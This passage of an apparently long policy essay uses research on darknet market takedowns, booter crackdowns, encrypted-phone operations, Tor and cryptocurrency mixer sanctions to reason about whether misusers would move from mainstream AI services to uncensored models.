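| Biological misuse | Requests to closed models | Anthropic's investigations | Low for both tiers |

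## What darknet markets show about displacement

Nobody has measured how many people turn to uncensored models when mainstream services become stricter. But researchers have measured similar moves in the online drug trade, where sellers advertise openly and customers leave reviews.

A darknet market is a website where strangers trade illegal goods, mostly drugs. People can reach it only with software that hides their location, such as the Tor browser. A buyer cannot sue a seller who cheats, so the markets rely on escrow and reputation. In escrow, the market or another service holds the buyer's payment, usually in cryptocurrency, and releases it once the buyer confirms the goods arrived. Buyers also rate sellers, so a seller with hundreds of good reviews has a lot to lose by cheating. Neither arrangement fully protects users from the people who run the market. *Collective Dynamics of Dark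 Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2019) studied 31 markets. Police raided nine of them, and 12 ended in an exit scam, in which the administrators vanish with their users' money.

### When the lawful supply tightens

On October 6, 2014, the US Drug Enforcement Administration limited the circumstances in which doctors could prescribe medicines containing hydrocodone, then the country's most commonly prescribed opioid painkillers, and ended automatic repeats. *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids* (Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues, 2018) examined whether trade then moved to darknet markets.

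The researchers used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a change with the trend after it. About every two weeks from September 2013 to July 2016, their software visited darknet markets, a total of 31 over the period, and recorded what each seller offered, where it shipped from and how many reviews it had received in the past 30 days. They used reviews to estimate sales, although only about 71 percent of purchases produce one. They then calculated each type of drug's share of all drug sales. For comparison, they tracked prescription sedatives, steroids and stimulants; illicit opioids such as heroin; and the same products shipped from other countries. A change caused by the new rule should have appeared mainly in prescription opioids shipped from the United States.

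By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7 percent of American sellers' drug sales (95 percent confidence interval 11.5 to 16.0). Martin and colleagues estimated that the share would have been 6.7 percent (3.7 to 9.6) without the rule. The difference amounts to about 4 percentage points a year. They found no comparable rise in sales of the other drugs or of prescription opioids shipped from other countries.

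Sales rose before the number of listings did, which suggests that sellers were responding to demand, as David Décary-Hétu, one of the researchers, argues in the University of Manchester's *US painkiller restrictions linked to increase in illegal online drug sales*. Buyers also moved towards stronger drugs. Fentanyl was the least purchased of four prescription opioids in the summer of 2014 and the second most purchased by July 2016. In terms of the earlier formula, people who left the lawful supply may have faced a higher risk of harm afterwards, as well as being harder for doctors to help.

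The comparison with other countries makes this better evidence than a before-and-after count, but the estimate is still uncertain. The researchers had only about a year of data from before the rule. The American share of prescription opioids was then rising by an estimated 2.4 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 4.0, so the real trend could have been a steep rise or a fall. Police also closed several of the markets a month after the rule took effect, which may have changed the mix of drugs on sale.

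Martin and colleagues write in their abstract that sales of illicit opioids did not change significantly. But their detailed results show these drugs' share of American darknet sales falling by 4.2 percentage points a year after the rule, which is just statistically significant. The share of prescription opioids rose by about as much. Opioids as a whole may therefore have gained no share of American darknet sales, and some of the apparent newcomers may have been existing customers who switched from heroin to pills.

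The study also measures shares instead of quantities. If a market made 1,000 sales, 67 of them prescription opioids, and then lost 500 of its other sales, the opioid share would double from 6.7 to 13.4 percent with no increase in opioid sales. This probably did not happen, because ElBahrawy and colleagues found that total darknet trade grew over these years. But we cannot tell from a share how many patients went online after losing a prescription, and the formula's d would require that number.

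It also cannot show whether Americans took more or fewer opioids in total. Prescriptions for the restricted medicines fell by 26 percent between June 2013 and June 2015, and darknet markets were a tiny part of the drug trade, so total use could have fallen even as online sales doubled. It could also have stayed the same if most people who switched bought from street dealers. *Regulating quasi-legal markets*, a study of laws on pain clinics, suggests looking at overdose deaths, because prescription records do not show when people switch to illegal drugs. *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments* did this for West Virginia and found that the pattern of deaths began to change around the time shipments of prescription opioids started to fall, in 2011. The timing does not prove that the fall in shipments caused the change, but deaths are a more direct measure of harm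 than market shares.

### When police close the markets

In November 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries closed Silk Road 2, Cloud 9, Hydra and other sites in Operation Onymous. In *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) followed dealers from those three named markets and from Agora and Evolution, two large markets that survived. The table shows the share of dealers the researchers could still find selling on Agora or Evolution afterwards.

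| Where the dealer sold before the operation | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 7% | 8% |
| Only on Agora or Evolution | 75% | 80% | 81% |
| On both kinds of market | 86% | 88% | 89% |

Some of the 92 percent of dealers in the first row may have kept selling. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni matched dealers by name, so they could not track anyone who chose an entirely new name, moved to a smaller market or went back to selling on the street. Estimated sales fell for about nine weeks, including on the two markets that police had not acted against, and then rose well above their earlier level. Prices hardly changed. Either many of the missing dealers had returned under new names or other dealers had taken over their customers, and the amount of drugs sold would be about the same in both cases.

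*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* also counted sellers, covering 39 markets, and found 627 fewer after Onymous. The number fell by 910 when Evolution, by then the largest market, closed the following year.

ElBahrawy and colleagues studied 24 closures between 2011 and 2019 and found a much faster recovery. They followed Bitcoin payments instead of names, using a database of 133 million transactions. Total trade across the markets recovered in nine days on average, and within three days in half of the cases. Onymous may have had a longer effect because it closed several markets at once, whereas most of the 24 closures affected only one.

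Five days after a typical closure, the number of regular users trading on another market was 85 percent of what the researchers would have expected without the closure. This figure is closer to the formula's d than any from Onymous, but it excludes the many people who bought only once. The users who moved also traded more, with a median of about $3,900 compared with $390 for those who did not move, so a count of people would understate how much of the trade survived.

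An 85 percent share would exceed every break-even share in the earlier examples, which ranged from 25 to 56 percent. But a person who moves from one drug market to a similar one probably does about as much harm as before, so the break-even share here is close to 100 percent. Closing a market can still reduce harm a little, at least for a few days. Pushing a patient from a pharmacy to a fentanyl dealer is much more dangerous, even if far fewer people make that move.

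### Why the Hansa operation worked differently

In the summer of 2017, police used displacement to their advantage. Dutch police secretly took control of a market called Hansa and ran it for 27 days. Meanwhile, the FBI shut down AlphaBay, the largest market, without announcing it, and many of its users fled to Hansa, where the Dutch had switched off message encryption. The Dutch police monitored about 1,000 transactions a day and collected 10,000 postal addresses, according to IDPC's *Crypto-market enforcement* (2018). On July 20, police announced what they had done.

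van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, studied the 220 sellers who joined the next leading market, Dream Market, that July and August. They searched for each seller's name and PGP key, a code that sellers use to prove their identity, on other markets. About half had come from AlphaBay alone (the text gives 40 percent, but the paper's chart and its count of 131 sellers with a known past both imply 50). Only 2 percent had come from Hansa alone, 8 percent had sold on both, and 40 percent had no traceable history.

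Van Wegberg and Verburgh treat the 2 percent as a sign that Hansa's sellers did not simply move to another market. But some of the gap between Hansa and AlphaBay reflects Hansa's smaller size. WIRED reports that Hansa had 3,600 dealers, while American officials counted 40,000 sellers on AlphaBay. Including sellers who had used both markets, 10 percent of Dream Market's newcomers had sold on Hansa and 58 percent on AlphaBay, so Hansa's sellers were not underrepresented for its size.

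The timing more persuasively suggests that some sellers abandoned their old identities. Sellers from AlphaBay began arriving immediately under their existing names. After the Hansa announcement, few more sellers with a known past arrived, but the number without one kept growing. Some of these were probably beginners, and the researchers had no figures from a normal month for comparison. But they also identified a few established sellers who had tried to start afresh, for instance because they had reused an email address.

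When police close a market, dealers can move to another one under the same name and encryption key, which their customers will recognise. After police announced that they had been running Hansa, its dealers had to assume that police could connect their names to messages, payments and perhaps an address. That made it dangerous to keep a name, but a dealer who dropped it lost years of good reviews. The announcement also gave everyone a reason to wonder who was running the next market. People still looked for one, and Dream Market's forum went from gaining about 20 users a day to more than 60.

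The tactic worked because police could guess where users would go. ElBahrawy and colleagues found that 66 percent of users who moved after a closure went to a single market, usually the largest one left. *The network of online stolen data markets* (2023) found that sellers' earlier movements between markets also predicted where they went after a police operation.

Police can damage trust in a market without running it. Gallo, Heath and colleagues (2026), in *How to Disrupt a Market*, tested two methods in an online game with 392 participants, divided into groups of three sellers and four buyers. When the researchers made 20 percent of deliveries fail, the players achieved 70 percent less of the possible gains from trade. Buyers did not know the cause, and many stopped buying. The failed deliveries also helped the biggest seller, whose share of sales was 59 percent, compared with 41 percent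 in an undisturbed market. When the researchers instead replaced 20 percent of ratings with random ones, little changed, perhaps because buyers relied on their own experience with a seller. The game had no second market, so it does not show whether customers of a damaged market would go elsewhere.

### Markets since 2025

Darknet trade has continued despite further closures. In June 2025, European police shut down Archetyp, which had more than half a million users and 17,000 listings, according to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*. HSToday's *Europe-Wide Takedown Hits Longest-Standing Dark Web Drug Market, Europol Says* reports that around 300 officers took part and that police arrested the administrator in Spain. Archetyp had gained from the earlier closure of a market called Flugsvamp 3.0. *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors* describes how Flugsvamp sellers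 rejected that market's official successor and followed their most successful colleagues to Archetyp.

Another large market, Abacus, closed in July 2025, and sellers moved to TorZon, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Darknet markets still took in nearly $2.6 billion in 2025, CybersecAsia reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* cites an estimate by the analytics company TRM Labs that payments linked to these markets rose 20 percent that year.

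Police have also gone after people who used markets that no longer exist. The Record's *Global law enforcement arrest 270 tied to dark web drug sales* describes one such operation, RapTor. *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026) describes another, which ran from May 2025 to October 2026 and targeted users of Archetyp and four other markets. A dealer who has moved to a new market can therefore still face arrest for sales on the old one. The risk is small for most users. Even if all 354 people had used Archetyp, they would be fewer than one in 1,000 of its users.

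Some sellers have left the large markets. ThaiCERT's *“Operation RapTor” Leads to Arrest of Over 270 Dark Web Traffickers* notes a shift to shops run by a single seller, and police in Operation TorNado also pursued sellers on encrypted messaging services. A seller on a messaging app can deal with known customers without a public listing. New customers have less protection, because a private chat has no independent escrow or reviews unless someone adds them. Researchers also lose the public listings they used to measure displacement, so there is little evidence of how much trade has moved.

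### How far the comparison with AI holds

A drug buyer has to keep buying, and each purchase gives police another chance to intercept a parcel or learn an address, but someone who has downloaded an uncensored model doesn't need to contact its producer again. If police took over the producer's account, they might learn who downloaded files from then on, but not what earlier users were doing. Those users' copies would also keep working if the producer lost their reputation.

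Closing a source of models therefore mainly affects new users and people who want a newer model. Trust does matter to them. More cases of malware hidden in uncensored models could discourage the cautious ones, much as failed deliveries discouraged buyers in the game by Gallo and colleagues. Police could not plant such malware themselves without endangering lawful users, who download the same files.

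The opioid study is also an imperfect guide to what happens when a mainstream AI service tightens its rules. Patients who depend on a painkiller have a stronger reason to look for another source than most people refused by a chatbot, so a smaller share of AI users may switch. But those patients must learn to use Tor and cryptocurrency and risk ordering illegal drugs by post. Downloading a model is easier and usually lawful, which would make switching more common. After Operation Onymous, dealers who already sold on a surviving market mostly carried on. Misusers who already have a local model installed would probably do the same after a ban, so they may be the greatest concern.

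Subscription services built on uncensored models are closer to darknet markets, because customers must keep paying and connecting to someone else's computer. The nearest case researchers have studied is the "booter", a website that charges as little as a few dollars a month to flood a target with traffic and knock it offline. Like Luciferus or Kriminal, booters sell an attack tool to people with little technical skill.

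*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) followed two waves of police action against booters. In December 2022, police seized 49 web addresses and took about half of all working booters offline. More than half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day, but their new addresses had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent. A second wave in May 2023 had little effect, and attack numbers stayed down for six weeks at most.

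British police also used a version of the Hansa tactic. They set up fake booters, waited for people to register and warned them that they were breaking the law. In an earlier campaign, they spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements with the same warning, and attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising. The effect ended soon after the advertisements stopped. Many booter customers are teenagers who do not realise that using one is illegal, which may explain why a warning deterred some of them.

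Fake AI services could be just as hard to recognise. Kriminal's customers could not easily tell that they were using Grok, and it would have been no easier to tell if the police were running the service. A warning would deter fewer people, however, because paying for a chatbot without refusals is not usually a crime. Displacement could also take a different form, because some customers of an AI service that police shut down could download a model instead. Few booter customers could build their own attack network, so most had to find another service or give up.

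## What encryption shows about ordinary users as cover

Criminals who lose an encrypted phone service can install the same messaging app as everyone else, whereas drug dealers who lose a darknet market need another place where buyers will look for them. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted it. Encryption now protects the messages of billions of people, most of whom never asked for it, and criminals get the same protection.

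### From munition to default

American companies once needed a licence to export strong encryption, because the law classed it as a munition. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) tells the history of the Clipper chip, which the government also proposed in 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's key so that investigators could listen in, an arrangement called key escrow. Using the chip was voluntary, and officials hoped it would become so common that criminals would use it too. Hardly anyone bought it, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the encryption while defeating the escrow. The Clinton administration began relaxing the export controls in 1996, according to *The Crypto Wars Are Here Again* (Hagemann, 2015).

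Other countries had plenty of encryption products while the controls were in force. A 1999 survey found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the exercise and found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. Help Net Security's *Government-mandated crypto backdoors are pointless, says report* notes that 44 percent of the foreign products were free and 34 percent were open source. Schneier and colleagues concluded that if American law forced companies to weaken their products, smart criminals could easily switch to foreign ones.

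The surveys are good evidence that a determined person could find an alternative, but weaker evidence that export controls achieved nothing, because nobody knows how many foreign products would have existed without the controls. Counting products also doesn't show how many people use each one. Most people, including most criminals, use whatever comes with their phone or whatever their friends use.

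That default changed in the 2010s. Apple began encrypting iPhones so that even it could not unlock them, and in 2016 the FBI tried to force it to help unlock the phone of Syed Farook, one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* treats that dispute as a continuation of the one over Clipper. Also in 2016, WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for its billion users. Only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company that carries a message cannot read it.

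### Phones made for secrecy

Some criminals still paid for special phones, such as the modified handsets that ran Sky ECC, a subscription messaging service. The supplier disabled the camera, microphone and GPS, so the phones could not make ordinary calls, according to Oerlemans and Royer (2023), *The future of data-driven investigations in light of the Sky ECC operation*. The table compares Sky ECC with two other networks whose messages police also read on a large scale.

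| Network | Users | What police obtained | Reported results | How police gained access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EncroChat | Over 60,000 | 115 million conversations | 6,558 arrests by June 2023 | They broke into the network |
| Sky ECC | About 170,000, of whom about 70,000 were probably active | About a billion messages | Over 1,200 convictions after almost five years | They broke into the network and decrypted messages |
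| ANOM | About 12,000 devices | 27 million messages | At least 800 arrests by June 2021 | The FBI ran the service |

Police had access to EncroChat from April 1, 2020. The company noticed on June 13 and told customers to throw their phones away, according to Security Affairs' *EncroChat dismantling led to 6,558 arrests and the seizure of $979M*. The ten weeks of access led to prosecutions that continued for years. Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) reports 197 "High Value Targets" among those arrested and close to €900 million seized or frozen. The number of arrests equals about 11 percent of EncroChat's users, although some of those arrested may never have owned one of its phones.

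Eurojust put the total number of Sky ECC users at about 170,000. But OCCRP's *Police Arrest 48 After Hacking Cryptophones in Belgium, Netherlands* reports that nearly 18,000 users in Belgium and the Netherlands made up about a quarter of active devices, which implies roughly 72,000 worldwide. That is consistent with HSToday's report that police were monitoring the messages of 70,000 users by mid-February 2021. Police had decrypted only about half of the intercepted messages when they announced the operation. Belga's *Already more than 1,200 people convicted in Sky ECC cases* says investigators have since identified nearly 5,000 potential suspects.

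The FBI and its partners built the ANOM app so that they received every message, which meant they didn't have to break into it. They arranged for another country to host the servers because, as American University explains, American law sets stricter conditions for intercepting messages inside the United States. Criminals recommended ANOM phones to one another.

### Why the phones gave their owners away

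Police began investigating EncroChat in 2017 because its phones kept turning up in operations against organised crime, according to OCCRP's *Encrochat Encrypted Phone Service Busts Result in 6.5K Arrests, €900M Seized* (2023). Eurojust reports that the Sky ECC investigation began similarly, after Belgian police found the service in use on phones they had seized from suspects. Police would have learned almost nothing from finding WhatsApp on a suspect's phone, because so many ordinary people use it.

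Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 2,000 serious criminals. Half use a special phone that only 100 other people own, and half use a messenger with 10 million ordinary users. Someone who owns the phone has a 91 percent chance of being a criminal, while someone who uses the messenger has a chance of about one in 10,000. If the criminals with the special phone switch to the messenger, the chance that any given messenger user is a criminal rises to only about one in 5,000. The criminals who switch gain almost perfect cover, and those already on the messenger lose very little of theirs.

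A network with few innocent users is also politically easier to attack. The Los Angeles Times' *How the FBI hoodwinked global crime networks* (2021) reports that an American official said every ANOM device had been used to further crime. The claim deserves some caution because it helped to justify the operation, but nobody could say the same of WhatsApp. A government that broke into WhatsApp in the same way would read the messages of billions of people it had no reason to suspect.

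These three networks are a biased sample because police noticed all of them. A small group with its own encrypted system may have escaped attention if police never found its phones in a search.

Roger Dingledine and Nick Mathewson, who helped create Tor, had set out the general argument years earlier. Tor relays internet traffic through several volunteers' computers, so that none of them alone can identify both the user and the site being visited. Dingledine and Mathewson's *Anonymity Loves Company* (2005) argues that a system's security depends partly on how many other people use it. If an observer knows only that one of N users sent a message, the chance of guessing the right one is 1/N. Even an expert who could use a difficult system perfectly should therefore care whether it is easy enough for everyone else.

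The mix of users matters as well as their number. Dingledine and Mathewson imagine someone joining a network of a thousand communists. Nobody can tell which user sent a message, but everyone assumes the sender is a communist. A thousand people with nothing in common would give much better cover. A presentation by the Tor Project (2009) makes the same point about police. An officer who visits a suspect's website from a police network looks like a police officer, and one who builds a private network with 25 users is obviously one of the 25. Police need ordinary people on the network to investigate unnoticed, just as criminals need them for cover.

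### How much of Tor's use is harmful

Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020), in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network*, tried to estimate what share of Tor's users do harm. They collected data from Tor entry nodes, the first computers that a user's traffic reaches, and counted the users who went on to hidden services, which are sites reachable only through Tor. About 6.7 percent of users did so on an average day in an average country. The share was 7.8 percent in politically free countries and 4.8 percent in countries that are not free, where more people need Tor to reach ordinary websites that their governments block.

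The figure depends on treating a visit to a hidden service as a sign of harmful use. Lindner's *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* defends this by citing earlier studies in which much of the traffic to hidden services went to drug markets and sites with images of child abuse. But some news organisations run hidden services for readers and whistleblowers, and police visit the criminal ones. The study also counts someone who uses Tor to break into an ordinary website as harmless. The first error overstates harmful use and the second understates it, and the study cannot show which is larger.

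Averaging across countries can also mislead. If 20 percent of 100 users in one country visit hidden services, and 5 percent of 100,000 users in another do, the average of the two countries is 12.5 percent, but the share of all users is about 5 percent. A daily figure also misses people who visit a drug market once a month and use Tor for other things the rest of the time. Someone buying a little cannabis counts the same as someone distributing abuse images, so the figure is a poor guide to whether Tor does more harm than good.

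The estimate is more useful as a measure of cover. If it is roughly right, there are about 14 other users for each suspected misuser on a given day. That is far more cover than EncroChat offered and far less than WhatsApp offers.

### Where the users went

Police and journalists agree that users moved after each takedown. When the FBI closed Phantom Secure, a Canadian service, in 2018, about 20,000 users looked for alternatives such as Sky ECC and EncroChat, according to Courthouse News. Corder, Perry and Spagat report that agents saw this and decided to build their own service instead of chasing the next one, much as Dutch police had exploited users' movement when they ran the Hansa market in 2017. Computer Weekly's *Police crack world's largest cryptophone network* describes crime groups switching from EncroChat to Sky ECC in 2020.

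None of these accounts includes the share of users who moved. ANOM had 12,000 devices, so at most about 17 percent of Sky ECC's roughly 70,000 active users could have moved there, assuming one device each. The real share must have been lower because ANOM already had customers when police broke up Sky. The other users may have bought another specialized phone, gone back to meeting in person, or started using Signal. Police would find those who switched to Signal hardest to count because they would be mixed in with its ordinary users.

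### The dispute in 2026

Governments now want to be able to read more of the data on mainstream services. In Britain, the dispute concerns Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud files on the customer's own devices. Without it, Apple holds the keys to much of what people store in iCloud and can comply with a warrant. The government secretly ordered Apple to retain the ability to access the content of iCloud accounts, and Apple withdrew the feature from British users in February 2025. A tribunal confirmed on November 19, 2026 that the order exists but has not yet considered whether it is lawful (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). It plans to do so in the first half of 2027. Two days after the ruling, customers outside Britain could still turn the feature on, according to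 *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

The government argues that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home or car, and that online data should be no different. Its critics say criminals would move elsewhere. But Martin cites a 2018 essay in which officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew the authorities had a means of access. The phone networks do not settle this, because EncroChat's customers left for a much stronger reason than the knowledge that a judge might one day approve access to one person's account. Police had read their messages for weeks, and the company had told them to throw away their phones.

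The European Union has moved in the other direction on encrypted messages, though perhaps not permanently. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for finding child sexual abuse material would have included scanning encrypted messages, but negotiators had provisionally excluded them by late November 2026, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). Temporary rules adopted in July let companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until April 2028. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo do so.

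Reuter also describes a leaked document, published on December 1, in which Ireland proposes removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. Ireland chairs the talks between governments. The German Bar Association warns that companies could then scan messages on a user's phone before encrypting them. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament wants scanning only of specific suspects and with a judge's approval. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the proposal, says in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning. Negotiators are due to finish on December 8.

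If messengers scanned users' phones, the effect on criminals' cover would depend on who else left those messengers. If 1,000 criminals moved to an obscure app with 100 other users, they would be as conspicuous as EncroChat's customers were. If 99,000 law-abiding people who dislike scanning moved with them, only about 1 percent of the app's users would be criminals, and having the app would be very weak evidence of crime.

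### Why mainstream AI offers less cover

A messaging company can deliver a message without reading it. A chatbot has to process a request to answer it, so the text normally reaches the operator's computers in readable form, and a filter there can check every request. Ordinary users still give a misuser some cover, as they did for the hacktivist whose requests blended in with those of the owners of stolen keys, but having many users does not stop the operator from checking each one.

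EncroChat's customers could therefore get both secrecy and cover by moving to a mass-market messenger, whereas a person who wants to keep AI misuse secret has to leave mainstream services for a model that nobody monitors. The difference would shrink if AI companies made themselves unable to read what passes through their services. Promising to store no text is a small step in that direction, although some services that make this promise still run automated checks.

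Ordinary users matter more outside the mainstream. A subscription service that sells AI without refusals resembles EncroChat in some ways. Its customers connect to one operator's computers, so police who gained access to those computers could read all of the customers' requests, and a payment to the service may itself look suspicious. Someone who downloads an uncensored derivative from Hugging Face has better cover, because novelists and security researchers download the same files. Refusals that drive such people away from mainstream services add to that cover, just as scanning could add law-abiding users to the obscure app. Estimating how good the cover is would require a figure like the one for Tor, but download counts cannot provide one because they do not show what people do with a model offline.

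Police would also gain less from breaking into a source of models than they did from breaking into EncroChat. EncroChat's users depended on a shared network, and each message had at least two parties, so one operation exposed tens of thousands of people. Police who seize a computer with a private model on it may find a record of its use, but that record will expose only one person.

Another difference is that encryption hides a plan the criminal can already carry out, while a model may supply an ability the person lacked, such as writing a working exploit. A criminal who loses encryption can still commit the crime, at a higher risk of arrest. Taking a model away can prevent the crime outright, but someone who finds an uncensored replacement may regain the ability as well as the secrecy. The phone takedowns are therefore better evidence of how people look for cover than of how much harm they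 do after they move.

The export controls of the 1990s are also an imperfect precedent. A small team anywhere could write good encryption software from published mathematics, and Schneier and colleagues found products from dozens of countries. Far fewer companies can afford to train a highly capable model. If a government persuaded them to stop publishing weights, it could reduce the supply of new open-weight models more than export controls reduced the supply of encryption, but it could do little about the weights people have already downloaded.

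## What cryptocurrency shows about regulated gateways

A criminal can stay on an encrypted messenger indefinitely, but one who takes payment in cryptocurrency usually has to go through a regulated company before spending the money. By supervising those companies, governments can constrain people they cannot reach directly. A *chokepoint* is a service that many users must go through and that a government can regulate.

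### From ransom to bank account

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin records every payment on a public ledger called a blockchain. The ledger identifies people only by addresses, which anyone can create for free. Users keep their coins in a wallet, which is a program that controls one or more addresses. They can pay each other without a company in between. Most people use an exchange to turn coins into dollars. In most large economies, the law requires exchanges to check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

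Suppose a hacker extorts $1 million in bitcoin from a hospital. The hospital tells the police which address it paid, and anyone can then watch the coins move. The hacker can split them among hundreds of new addresses, but the ledger records each transfer. Few landlords or car dealers accept bitcoin, so the hacker needs someone who will pay dollars for it. Large exchanges have the most buyers, but they know their customers' names and compare incoming coins with lists of suspicious addresses. If an exchange finds a match, it can freeze the coins and tell the police who owns the account.

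The hacker can try to hide the trail with a mixer, which pools many people's coins so that observers cannot tell which withdrawals belong to whom, or with a privacy coin such as Monero, whose ledger conceals who paid whom and how much. The hacker can also sell to a broker who does not ask where the coins came from, but the broker charges for the risk and then has to sell the coins to somebody else. Exchanges cannot stop transfers between private wallets, but their checks make stolen coins less valuable.

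TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) supports this account. The company, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, found that more than $60 billion moved from illicit wallets to identifiable services in 2025, with the largest share going to exchanges and similar businesses. This figure excludes coins that never reached such a service, so it does not show how many criminals can do without one. The ransomware group Akira, which took in $150 million that year, repeatedly changed its laundering methods, but since August 2025 it has usually cashed out through the same global company. This group evidently needed a gateway, and the one it used had apparently failed to stop it.

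Stricter gateways also displace activity to other services. TRM Labs reports that between 2024 and 2025, flows between sanctioned entities and centralised exchanges fell by nearly 30 percent, while flows through decentralised services and services that ask for no identification rose by more than 200 percent. It does not give the amounts, so the share of the lost business that moved is unclear. For example, if flows through exchanges fell from $100 million to $70 million and flows through the alternatives rose from $5 million to $15 million, only a third of the lost business would have moved.

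### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain, resembles an open-weight model in that its developers published the software in 2020 in a form that nobody, including them, could change or switch off. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 or 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), and later withdraws the same amount to a new address. As with Tor, a user's anonymity depends on the number of other users, in this case those who have deposited the same amount.

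On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, barring Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury said people had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff study, uses Ethereum's public records from January 2020 to December 2023 to compare activity before and after the announcement.

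Average weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72 percent. The number of new addresses making deposits each week fell by about three-quarters. The study does not compare Tornado Cash with mixers that weren't sanctioned, and cryptocurrency prices had been falling since late 2021, so the sanctions may not explain the whole decline. But they clearly had an effect, because the token that gives holders a vote on how Tornado Cash operates had been rising until the day before the announcement, then lost about 60 percent of its value within days.

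Many users withdrew their money at first, and then the pools slowly refilled. Average holdings in the three smaller pools ended up about 2,360 ether higher than before the sanctions, but the 100-ether pool held about 4,310 ether less, so the total was lower. The drop in the 100-ether pool matters to large-scale launderers because moving 10,000 ether takes 100 deposits there and 1,000 in the next pool down. With fewer people using the pools, withdrawals were also easier to match to deposits.

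The software kept working, so the decline must have had other causes. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, which made the service harder to use for people who could not operate the software directly. Some exchanges began blocking transactions that involved its addresses, so coins that had passed through it became harder to sell. Brownworth and colleagues could not separate these effects from users' fear of breaking the law.

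They also studied the companies that add transactions to Ethereum's ledger. Businesses called builders assemble transactions into blocks, and others called proposers choose which block to add next. Twelve builders made 79 percent of all blocks, so they could have shut Tornado Cash out almost entirely. Most did not try until August 2023, when a court ruled that the sanctions could lawfully apply to software. Builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks then stopped including Tornado Cash transactions.

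One large builder, Titan, kept accepting them. Titan made 10.6 percent of blocks, and Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so a user who relied on Titan alone would have waited about two minutes on average. One willing company was enough to keep the mixer usable, though the mixer might have become much slower if Titan had also refused.

Proposers earned lower fees from blocks with Tornado Cash transactions, so Brownworth and colleagues conclude that those who accepted such blocks did so for philosophical reasons. But some proposers may not have bothered to filter, which would produce the same data. The lower fees may also come from other differences between the blocks, not from the Tornado Cash transactions.

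### Delisting and prosecution

In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash software that nobody could control. The law let the Treasury block only property, and the court reasoned that nobody could own such software. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory* says a "Tornado Cash loophole" lets some of the worst mixers escape US sanctions.

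Prosecutors pursued the developers separately. In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Such cases may discourage people from writing similar software, but they cannot remove the code the developers have already published.

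Police have more options when a mixer has an operator. German and Swiss authorities seized the servers of the mixer Cryptomixer, along with about 12 terabytes of internal data that could help them identify its customers. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the operator of another mixer, Bitcoin Fog, lost an appeal against his conviction. An AI subscription service without refusals is in the same position as Cryptomixer, while a downloaded model is closer to Tornado Cash.

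Ransomware groups have not generally returned to mixers since the sanctions ended. TRM Labs found that the groups' use of mixers fell by 37 percent over 2024 and 2025, while their use of bridges, which move value from one blockchain to another, grew by 66 percent. Bridges are faster but often leave a trail that investigators can follow. TRM Labs has recently seen some payments from Akira's victims go into Tornado Cash, but describes these as isolated cases.

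### Which assets criminals use

A *stablecoin* is a token designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Stablecoins have replaced Bitcoin as the main asset in cryptocurrency crime, even though the companies behind the largest ones, such as Tether, can freeze the tokens at any address.

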